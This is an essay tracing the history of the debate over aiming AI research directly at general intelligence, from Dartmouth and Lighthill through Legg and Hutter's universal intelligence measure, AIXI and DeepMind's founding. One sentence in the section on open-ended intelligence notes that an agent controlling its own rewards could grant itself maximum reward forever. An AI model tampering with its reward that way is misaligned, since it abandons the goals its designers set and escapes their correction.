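# Solving Intelligence as a Research Mission: The Case For and Against Aiming Directly at AGI

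## The claim to be judged, and why AI had set it aside by 2000

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. Most work in artificial intelligence (AI) has had narrower aims, such as reading handwriting, translating a text or winning at chess. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s over whether it is sensible to aim at general intelligence directly, or whether it might come, if at all, as a distant by-product of work on particular problems.

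The best-known attempt to aim directly at AGI is DeepMind, a company founded in London in 2010. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis recalled the original business plan in a Stanford conversation published by McDowell (2026): "step one, solve intelligence, step two, use it to solve everything else." Hassabis said the plan confused investors, but the founders meant it. They used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI and, ideally, coming to understand the mind along the way. Hassabis used "everything else" to mean mainly the big questions in science and medicine.

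The plan is short enough to pass for a single claim, but it holds at least five.

- General intelligence is one problem, and a tractable one. There is something to solve, in other words, and not just a long list of unrelated skills. In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), Hassabis points to the human brain as the only existence proof: minds that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to invent the scientific method and build jets.
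- People can reach it within decades. If so, it is a goal that an organisation can fund and staff.
- Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and neuroscience are the way to get there. Hassabis studied the brain partly to find ideas for algorithms.
- Aiming at it directly works better than building systems for single tasks and hoping that generality will follow. Hassabis told a Google audience, as International Business Times UK reported, that the idea was "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI".
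- Reaching it would be good for people.

A critic may reject any one of these claims and accept the others. Someone can believe that AGI is possible and close, and oppose building it for that reason. Someone else can accept that the brain is a physical system whose abilities a machine could share, and still think that the methods of 2010 were the wrong ones. The claims do depend on each other slightly, since the case for an Apollo programme would be weak, whatever its other merits, if general intelligence were centuries away. But evidence for one is often no evidence for another. A program that learns to play games well provides some evidence about reinforcement learning, but almost none about whether AGI would do people good.

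### Basic concepts

A narrow AI system does one task or a few related tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the standard example. Hassabis, then a student, was more impressed by Kasparov, who played the machine on nearly equal terms and could also speak five languages, practise politics and drive a car. People who want general AI hope to close this gap in range more than any gap in skill.

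A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple curve or threshold. One layer of units feeds the next. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built an early example, the Mark I Perceptron. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes its crude 400-pixel camera, which fed 512 weights that drove eight outputs. The machine learned to recognise shapes from examples rather than from handwritten rules. Training strengthened some weights and weakened others until the outputs fitted the examples.

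Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a network with one layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Adding layers removes this limit but makes it hard to tell which weights caused a mistake. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a solution called backpropagation. It works backwards from the error at the output, calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. Deep learning applies the same method to networks with many layers.

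Reinforcement learning concerns an agent that acts in some environment. At each step the agent is in a state, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. The value of a state, under a given policy, is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

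Here E stands for the expected, or average, result, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose the environment is a corridor, the agent always walks forward, and the only reward is 1 for stepping onto the last square. With γ at 0.9, the square beside the last has a value of 1, the square before that 0.9, and the next one back 0.81. An agent that starts out knowing none of this can learn it by correcting its estimate after every step:

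V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

The new state is s′, and α sets the size of the correction. On the first walk down the corridor, only the square beside the reward gains value. On the second walk, the square before it gains some too, and over more walks the estimates spread back to the start. An agent free to choose its direction can then step towards higher values.

Reinforcement learning appeals to people interested in general intelligence because the same loop describes a board game, a robot arm or anything else that yields a score. A table of values can cover every state in a corridor, but camera images have far too many possible states for one. Hassabis recalled that when DeepMind began, researchers had used reinforcement learning mostly on toy problems like little grid worlds, and that it was not clear it could scale up to anything major.

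A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Training on a large body of text raises the probability it assigns to the words that actually come next. To write, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. In the 1970s, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM was already using the probabilities of one word following another to work out what a speaker had said. Much of the group's text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the group's system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words. According to Communications of the ACM, nobody at IBM thought of this as AI. Modern language models use neural networks to make the prediction, and developers often train them further to follow instructions, reason or act.

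### Programs that were meant to solve anything

AI began with the aim of general intelligence. In August 1955 four researchers asked for funds to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) based the plan on the conjecture that one can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The topics included language, neuron nets, abstraction, creativity and self-improvement. The researchers expected a significant advance on one or more of these problems, though people sometimes say they promised to solve intelligence in a summer.

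Their guess about the main difficulty has held up less well than the conjecture. They allowed that the computers of 1955 might be too small and slow for many of the brain's higher functions, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought the obstacle was their inability to write the right programs. Yet the speech recognition and neural networks that eventually worked needed vast amounts of computer time and training data, which nobody had in 1955.

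Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, supplied the first real grounds for optimism. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Whitehead and Russell derived mathematics from logic. Two years later they built the General Problem Solver, which kept the solving method separate from the problem so that one program could take on many. The user supplied a starting state, a goal and a list of permitted operations. The program compared its current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If that operation could not yet be applied, the program set a subgoal of making it applicable. This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* traces these rules of thumb, or heuristics, to the ways people solve problems. The program solved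 the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, and others about as hard.

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh, published in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that it made an argument as well as a boast. Operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, had dealt with well-structured problems, where the goal is a number and a known method will find it. But Simon argued that most decisions that matter are ill-structured. The answer may be words, as when an executive drafts a sick-leave policy, and often no algorithm exists. He thought heuristic programs had begun to open up such problems. He predicted that within ten years computers would win the world chess championship, discover and prove an important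 new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. He also expected the range of problems machines could handle to match that of the human mind in "a visible future".

Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. One of the mathematicians was Richard Bellman, whose work on dynamic programming underlies the value equations above.

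Chess took forty years instead of the ten Simon had forecast. People usually remember the missed date, but the forecast had a second problem. Simon had treated chess as a step toward the whole range of human thought, and Deep Blue's engineers fulfilled his forecast with a machine that could play chess and nothing else. Anyone who names a milestone for general intelligence runs the same risk that a narrow system will reach it.

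The General Problem Solver had a related weakness. It would accept any problem, provided that a person had already turned the problem into discrete states and operations. For an executive dealing with a sick-leave policy, that is most of the work. Newell knew this but, at least in his case, never gave up the general aim. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), he spent the next three decades on the inflexibilities that kept such programs from becoming a theory of the whole mind, and he was still working on them in his last book, in 1990.

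### Dreyfus and the facts that do not fit on a list

According to Brey (2001), RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess this work through his brother Stuart, who worked there. His scathing report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), found that game playing, problem solving and translation had each seen quick early success and bold forecasts, then stalled. Pattern recognition, on which Dreyfus thought further progress in the other three depended, had not had even the early success. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and learned mainly how complicated language is. A supposedly new machine proof in geometry turned out to go back to Pappus, around 300 AD. Dreyfus wrote that calling such results progress towards intelligence was like the first man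 to climb a tree claiming progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus needed an argument that the stall was not temporary. He started from a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud, who begins by noticing that a rook is undefended and only then works through the possible moves. Simon's programs imitated the second step but had no counterpart to the first, which Dreyfus thought people do through a peripheral awareness of the whole board.

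The problem is worse outside games. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, its past performance and the jockey, but occasionally the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, and one that works from a fixed list will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice. Choosing at random from the neglected facts does not help, because someone would first have to list them, and in ordinary life that list would be endless.

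This is a strong argument against writing intelligence down as explicit rules over discrete facts, but a weaker one against AGI. Dreyfus was more careful than his title suggests. He accepted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, and that people might one day build a device that works as it does. He quoted Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth four, hoping for a computer that would operate "in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". But he denied that a digital computer could ever be that device in practice, because he believed it could only handle information that is already discrete and unambiguous. He gave little thought to a network that runs on a digital computer and learns from examples what is relevant. That alternative already existed. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described two rival schools, one built on symbols and problem solving, the other on simulated neurons and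 learning.

Dreyfus also thought the limit was near. He was wrong about chess, where within seven years of his paper the best programs were playing at the level of an English county club. The people he criticized took it badly. Papert's draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter headed "Liars?" on Dreyfus's charges against Simon.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

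Sir James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, wrote the most damaging report. Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most university research in the field, had asked him for an outsider's view, and he spent two months reading and writing to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, 1973) split the subject into advanced automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that he called building robots, by which he meant any program that imitates a human ability without doing a useful job. He found respectable work in automation and brain modelling, but he thought the bridge, which carried the hope of a general machine, had failed.

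Lighthill singled out one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. As a program's stock of facts or options grows, the number of ways to combine them grows far faster. In chess, a typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million positions, and looking ten moves ahead means examining nearly 3,000 trillion. Each additional move multiplies the work by about 35, so faster computers help very little.

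To avoid this, a program has to ignore most of the possibilities, and that takes knowledge of which ones deserve attention. In the work Lighthill reviewed, that knowledge had come from people. Chess programs judged positions with a formula that human players had devised. Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, did well because its builders had studied the chemistry closely. Terry Winograd's much-admired program could hold a conversation in English, but only about blocks on an imaginary table. The more human expertise a program contained, the better it did, but that expertise did not carry over to the next problem. Lighthill concluded that the general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", though some of his correspondents were then predicting an all-purpose intelligence for the 1980s.

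The field's defenders had some fair complaints. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, noted that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, whose comments appeared alongside the report, argued that the middle category was basic research rather than a bridge, and that it had its own aim of finding out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. On that view, it should not have been judged by what it had done for automation.

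Neither complaint refutes the explosion, which is arithmetic. Lighthill's argument is weakest where he assumes, almost in passing, that useful knowledge would keep coming from people because it had so far. He considered learning, but judged that for speech it seemed feasible only with tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. IBM's statistical system exceeded that limit within about a decade. Much later, Hassabis gave a more general reply. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, but a network that has learned which moves are plausible lets a program search only those. The explosion remains, but the program avoids most of it by using knowledge that nobody had to write down.

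None of that was available in 1973. Lighthill also declined to speculate beyond the end of the century, and his pessimism about general systems held up over that period. British institutions lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### Brooks, and a field that stopped talking about it

Many researchers in the United States therefore deliberately built human expertise into their programs. Expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from specialists, brought AI from the laboratory into companies in the 1980s. They were narrow by design, and their sales later slumped. An archived encyclopedia entry, *AI winter*, dates the collapse of the market for specialised AI computers to 1987 and the end of new AI spending under the US military's Strategic Computing Initiative to 1988.

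Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at MIT, saw a different problem with the retreat. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," he complained, and said researchers had withdrawn into specialised subproblems. His 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* pointed out that most of evolution went into creatures that sense and move, and that language and expert reasoning appeared only at the very end. Brooks inferred that sensing and moving are the hard part and that the rest may be fairly simple once they are in place. He therefore proposed building complete, simple robots that survive in ordinary rooms, and adding abilities one layer at a time. The lowest layer keeps the robot from hitting things, the next makes it wander, and another sends it towards places it can see in the distance. Each layer connects sensors directly to motors, without a central model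 of the world, because the robot can always look at the world itself.

Like Dreyfus, Brooks believed that AI researchers had been doing the hard part themselves. Once a person has reduced a room to a few symbols for blocks and positions, the program needs little intelligence to do the rest.

Brooks wanted to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but he objected to trying for it directly. His robots worked, and by the early 2000s a company he founded with his students had put millions of robotic vacuum cleaners into homes. But the layers that let robots handle walls and carpets did not build up into language or reasoning. The record therefore supports Brooks on how to make a robust machine, but gives little support to his idea of the order in which intelligence has to develop.

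Grants for AI became harder to get after the 1980s boom, which reduced openings for graduate students and postdocs, and combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Inside companies, groups could no longer expect the AI label to bring them money or respect. Some carried on under other names, and expert-system methods came back as "business logic". Communications of the ACM found no sign that established professors left in large numbers, so the risk fell mainly on people without secure jobs, who were also the ones who would have had to start a new push for general intelligence. This evidence covers AI as a whole, so it is partly an inference that talk of thinking machines in particular could damage a career. The inference is reasonable, because if less ambitious AI research had trouble finding money, work on thinking machines can hardly have done better.

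The work became more varied and in some ways better. It included probabilistic reasoning, statistical language processing, and neural networks that read the amounts on bank cheques. Lighthill was roughly right when he predicted in 1972 that over the next twenty-five years the field would split into specialities, each tied more closely to its own applications than to any common project. Two general conferences had once dominated AI, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread across about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks.

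## 2000 to 2010: A name, a formal definition and a date for general intelligence

While most of AI was splitting into specialities, a few researchers returned to the 1955 aim of general machine intelligence. Between about 2000 and 2010, they named it, defined it mathematically and forecast a date for it. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, contributed to all three.

### A title for a book

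The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper warned about war and considered how self-copying factories and thinking machines would affect the balance of power. Gubrud used the phrase for systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a mine or planning a battle. Gubrud thought that people limited the scale of arms production and war because they tire, make mistakes and sometimes resist. A factory could copy machines without giving each one twenty years of schooling, and Gubrud expected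 countries afraid of falling behind to race to build them.

Gubrud's paper had no influence on AI research, and the phrase was later coined again independently. *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, dates the second coinage to about 2002, when he was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on ways to build broadly capable machines. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for a better one. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the alternatives less. One was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", would belittle Deep Blue, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper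 only a few years later, though the two men worked near each other in Maryland.

The name also echoed the g factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Psychologists infer g from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The comparison can mislead because machines need not follow this pattern, as Deep Blue had shown. Goertzel conceded that "general" was an awkward word, since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. In 2007 he and his colleague Pei Wang settled on a more modest meaning, that an AGI has the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given the right experience. This meaning depends on what a system can learn, so a machine that starts out knowing very little could still qualify.

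A small field grew up around the name. According to Wang's online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), which shares its title with the book, about 40 researchers attended a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. They agreed that intelligence was worth studying as a whole, but not on what AGI was or how to build it. Mainstream AI researchers were cool towards the idea, so the group started its own conference, held every year since 2008, and a journal in 2009. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Goertzel remembers that if you talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". This is one recollection from someone involved, but it fits other signs that such talk could hurt a career.

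In the workshop's proceedings, Wang and Goertzel replied to eight common objections to AGI. Some critics held that AGI was impossible, or that there was no such thing as general intelligence. Others thought that special-purpose systems would always do better, that it was too early to start, or that the result would be dangerous. All of these except the last are reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive, or that this kind of work will produce it, rather than reasons not to want it.

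### Intelligence as a weighted sum

People trying to build general intelligence need a way to tell whether they are getting closer. IQ scores are unsuitable because they compare a person with other people. Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, also did not want to rely on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, because it rewards human quirks such as typing errors and slow arithmetic. They collected some 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

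The agent, written π, is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything seen and done so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that uses the same history to assign a probability to each possible next observation and reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins each round and pays a dollar if the agent correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

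This is the reinforcement learning loop with a small alteration. Researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ, but any fixed γ limits how far ahead an agent has reason to look. At 0.95, the limit is about 20 steps. Looking five steps ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but far too little for chess, and Legg and Hutter did not want their definition of intelligence to depend on a choice of γ. They dropped the discount and instead required that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1. The agent's score in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect there, which always lies between 0 and 1.

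For the "wide range of environments", Legg and Hutter took every environment whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate. This leaves out very little, since no established law of physics falls outside it. But the list is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally, and they had to choose weights. They used Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be scored as wrong on an IQ test.

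To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print it. A trillion random digits have a high K, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will do. An environment gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit in its shortest program halves its influence. The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its scores:

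Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum covers all computable environments μ. Deep Blue gets a very low total because it scores well only in chess, and chess is complex enough to carry little weight. A crude program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, would get a higher total. It would play terrible chess, but it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. This matches what Hassabis noticed in 1997 about Kasparov and Deep Blue.

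Some critics argued that no such measure could work, citing a "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other when all possible problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter replied that their measure gives more weight to simple, regular environments, where a good learner has something to learn. Their reply is sound, but it makes much of the theory depend on those weights.

### AIXI, the best agent nobody can build

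Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible total, which he called AIXI. At every step, AIXI considers all the computable environments it might be in, each with a starting weight of 2^(−K), and adjusts each weight according to how well that environment predicts everything that has happened so far. Then it works through every possible course of future actions and results, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that AIXI's behaviour converges on the best possible in any environment where a general agent could achieve that.

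AIXI comes top partly because Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike set out the general result that an agent has maximal intelligence in this sense exactly when it is optimal relative to the chosen weights.

Neither AIXI nor an agent's score on the measure can be computed exactly. Calculating K means finding the shortest program, which requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can always tell whether a running program will eventually stop. Even if K were available, AIXI would still have to search all possible futures, an extreme case of Lighthill's combinatorial explosion. Hutter avoided that problem by assuming unlimited computing power.

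AIXI therefore gives some support to the idea that general intelligence is one problem, because a single rule does best across the whole range, but it doesn't suggest that the problem is tractable. Other researchers, including Wang, had defined intelligence as coping with limited knowledge and resources, which makes efficiency central. Legg and Hutter disagreed, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. That seems right about how people use the word, but anyone who wants to build AGI has to work within limits. Legg and Hutter accepted that finding efficient algorithms was a key goal of AI, but their formula doesn't show how to find them.

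### Who chooses the reference machine?

The most serious objection concerns K. The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter had to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to measure lengths. To see why the choice matters, suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents. The specialist is perfect in A and poor elsewhere, while the generalist is fairly good everywhere.

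| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The specialist's total is 0.250 + 0.0125 + 0.003, or 0.266. The generalist's is 0.7 × (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32), or 0.284, so the generalist is more intelligent. A different reference machine could have a built-in instruction useful for writing A, so that A's shortest program takes one bit instead of two and A's weight rises to 1/2. With that machine, the specialist gets 0.516 and the generalist 0.459, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

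Legg and Hutter knew about this. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any K, which they said gives some protection. It works well for very complex things, where a few extra bits hardly matter. But an environment's weight halves with each extra bit of K, so a translator only ten bits long could change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. A few bits matter most for the simple environments, which dominate the sum.

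Legg and Hutter also suggested allowing only simple reference machines. They added that the order of the elementary agents they had examined was not very sensitive to any natural choice of machine, and that they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. This makes sense because an agent that does at least as well as another in every environment will rank at least as high whatever the weights are. The choice of machine can reverse a ranking only when each agent does better than the other in some environment. Unfortunately, that includes most comparisons between a specialist and a generalist, which the measure was meant to settle. Legg and Hutter admitted that they had found no elegant solution.

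Legg returned to the problem after joining DeepMind. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) called it perhaps the most worrying problem the measure faced, and tried to find out how serious it was in practice. They generated random programs in BF, a very simple programming language with eight symbols, to serve as environments. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so the sampling weighted the environments without any need to calculate K. Legg and Veness threw out any program that ran too long. They also reversed the rewards about half the time, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

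Legg and Veness tested a random agent, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard reinforcement learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. They ran most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order they had expected, with MC-AIXI first. In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower, because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape, or the order in which it delivered rewards and observations, made little difference.

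The result is encouraging but limited. Legg and Veness noted that they had tried only one reference machine, with minor variations, though they were somewhat reassured that it was the first they had picked. Their learning agents were also all general learners of differing power, with no brilliant specialist like the one in the example above, so the test hardly addressed the comparison most likely to go wrong. Legg and Veness also suggested choosing a reference machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. This would give weight to the problems an agent is likely to meet, but somebody would have to decide what the world is like before measuring anything, and the measure would no longer be universal in the sense its inventors wanted.

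Hutter himself later went further than most critics. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective", and that an unlucky choice of reference machine can make even AIXI misbehave drastically. A system that only predicts can correct a bad starting assumption because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, but an agent learns mainly about the actions it tries. If its initial weights make it nearly certain that opening a door leads to disaster, it will leave the door shut and never find out. This challenges the hope that highly intelligent agents would be unaffected by the choice of machine. The hope may still hold for natural machines, since Leike and Hutter's worst cases came from unlucky or adversarial ones, but nobody has a neutral test of which machines are natural. They still thought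 AIXI might serve as a gold standard relative to the chosen machine.

Another difficulty is that people might not score very well on universal intelligence. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from human senses, and Legg and Hutter thought it possible that some learning algorithms would beat us on their measure. Legg and Veness described a related test in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small artificial environments full of random transitions. They suspected that such patterns just suit algorithms. A machine could therefore score highly on universal intelligence and still be unable to do an ordinary office job. Wang lists the ability to solve all computable problems and the ability to solve all the problems that humans can as separate meanings of "general". The second is closer to what investors and the public have come to mean by AGI.

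Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, objected to the whole framework. They argued that it begins with an agent, an environment and a goal already in place, while real intelligence starts earlier, with working out what the problem is. The General Problem Solver had the same weakness, because somebody had to turn the sick-leave policy into states and operations first. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to write the reward. Legg and Hutter had folded the goal into the environment for convenience, and they noted that an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever. The objection is fair, but the proposed replacement is hard to use. Weinbaum and Veitas described intelligence as the process by which agents and goals take shape, and they accepted that this concept "can never be spoken of clearly". An engineer cannot measure progress with it.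 Legg and Hutter's formula, despite its faults, defines what would count as more general in terms of agents and rewards, which researchers already knew how to program.

### Human-level AI by 2028

In December 2009 Legg also forecast human-level AI for around 2025 to 2028, with a 90 per cent chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a sceptical blog post by Al Fin, preserves much of his reasoning. Legg expected computers that could do 10¹⁸ calculations per second to be common by 2020, and concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore". The main question would then be how to find the right algorithms. The Dartmouth group had made a similar claim in 1955 and was wrong about the hardware by a very wide margin. Legg at least had a number and a trend to support his claim, but an argument from computing power can only show when hardware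 will stop being an obstacle.

When he made the forecast, Legg, a future founder of DeepMind, looked for the algorithms in the brain, which he thought was "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". It seemed to contain a reinforcement learning system that corrected its estimates of value step by step, much as in the corridor example. He saw the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as the hard part. Neuroscientists could not yet watch it working in enough detail, and he doubted that their work on it would help AGI researchers for at least five years. Instead, he guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years, using layered networks and similar models that learn to generate sequences like the ones they have seen.

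Al Fin replied that engineers would need longer than Legg thought, because human intelligence is not algorithmic and so gave them no working template to copy. The post offers little argument for this beyond the brain's complexity, and a tidier program could still match what a messy brain does. Legg had already made the post's other point, that fast computers do not produce intelligence on their own.

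On the last day of 2011, Legg said he was leaving the forecast unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, provided that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal curve rises to a peak and then falls slowly. The peak is the mode, or single most likely year, and the long tail of later dates makes the mean later than the mode. This is a sensible shape for forecasting a hard project, which can finish decades late but has a limit on how early it can finish.

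In an interview that year, Legg had also given a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. These figures do not quite fit his other forecast, because a log-normal curve starting in 2012 with that mode and mean reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent at roughly 2021, 2027 and 2036. He was evidently surer about the middle of the forecast than about its edges, and the exact years do not deserve much weight. But people could check his range within a working lifetime. The middle of it has looked much less eccentric since September 2026, when executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, although the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition.

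He also made a shorter-term prediction. He expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019, with basic vision, hearing, control of movement and language. It would have learned nearly all of this instead of being programmed with it, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By 2019 researchers had rudimentary learned versions of the separate abilities, but apparently nobody had combined them all in one system. DeepMind's Gato, which people later proposed as the proto-AGI, came in 2022. The prediction was still good by the standards of AI forecasts, though the word "basic" made it a little easier to meet.

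The interviewer asked for a milestone after which human-level AI would be less than five years away. Legg called the question difficult, then suggested that we would be getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and "transfer understanding across games". Simon's chess milestone had failed because a machine could reach it with no other abilities. Legg's is harder to reach that way because the machine must carry something over from one game to the next, which rules out both a separate program for each game and a single learning method that starts afresh every time.

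Legg still ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe people out within about a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money spent on the problem, but he did not think researchers could solve it before building AGI. They did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, and he thought any abstract analysis of AGI's safety would be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

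## 2010 to 2018: DeepMind and OpenAI make general intelligence a company's goal

In March 2010 Legg gave a seminar at Oxford on what AI researchers could learn from the layout of the brain. According to the abstract in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), he thought neuroscientists understood the brain only in part, but that what they knew already offered useful ideas for designing AGI. Legg was then a researcher at University College London (UCL), where he had met Hassabis, a former video-game designer who had gone there in 2005 for a doctorate in neuroscience. In November 2010 the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, whom Hassabis had known since his schooldays.

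### Copying the brain's software

Hassabis had presented the plan in public that August at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for 1843 magazine, that Hassabis stalled before saying "AGI". He then described two ways of building it and rejected both.

One approach was symbolic AI, in which researchers write down the rules a thinking system would need. Hassabis thought the brain's mental architecture was too subtle for anyone to describe this way, and Dreyfus had concluded something similar in 1965. Another approach was to reproduce the brain's physical network in a computer. Hassabis compared the size of that job to mapping every star in the universe. He also thought it was aimed at the wrong level, like studying a computer's transistors to learn how Microsoft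 Excel works.

Hassabis proposed to work between the two, on how the brain processes information. Two days before the talk, he said in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that he wanted the brain's algorithms and did not much care how neurons and chemicals carried them out. The brain works under constraints that silicon does not share, so a machine could run the same algorithm in a completely different way. He thought AGI through whole-brain emulation, which means copying a brain's cells and connections in detail, was "at least 50 years away". His example of a better approach was HMAX, a vision program from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT. Some cells in the visual system respond to a feature such as an edge at one spot, and others respond to the same feature anywhere in a wider area. HMAX alternates layers that do these two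 jobs, without simulating the cells themselves.

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) argued for studying the brain because the space of possible designs for a general intelligence is vast and very few of those designs work. A blind search would probably fail, but the brain is one design that does work, so it shows roughly where to look.

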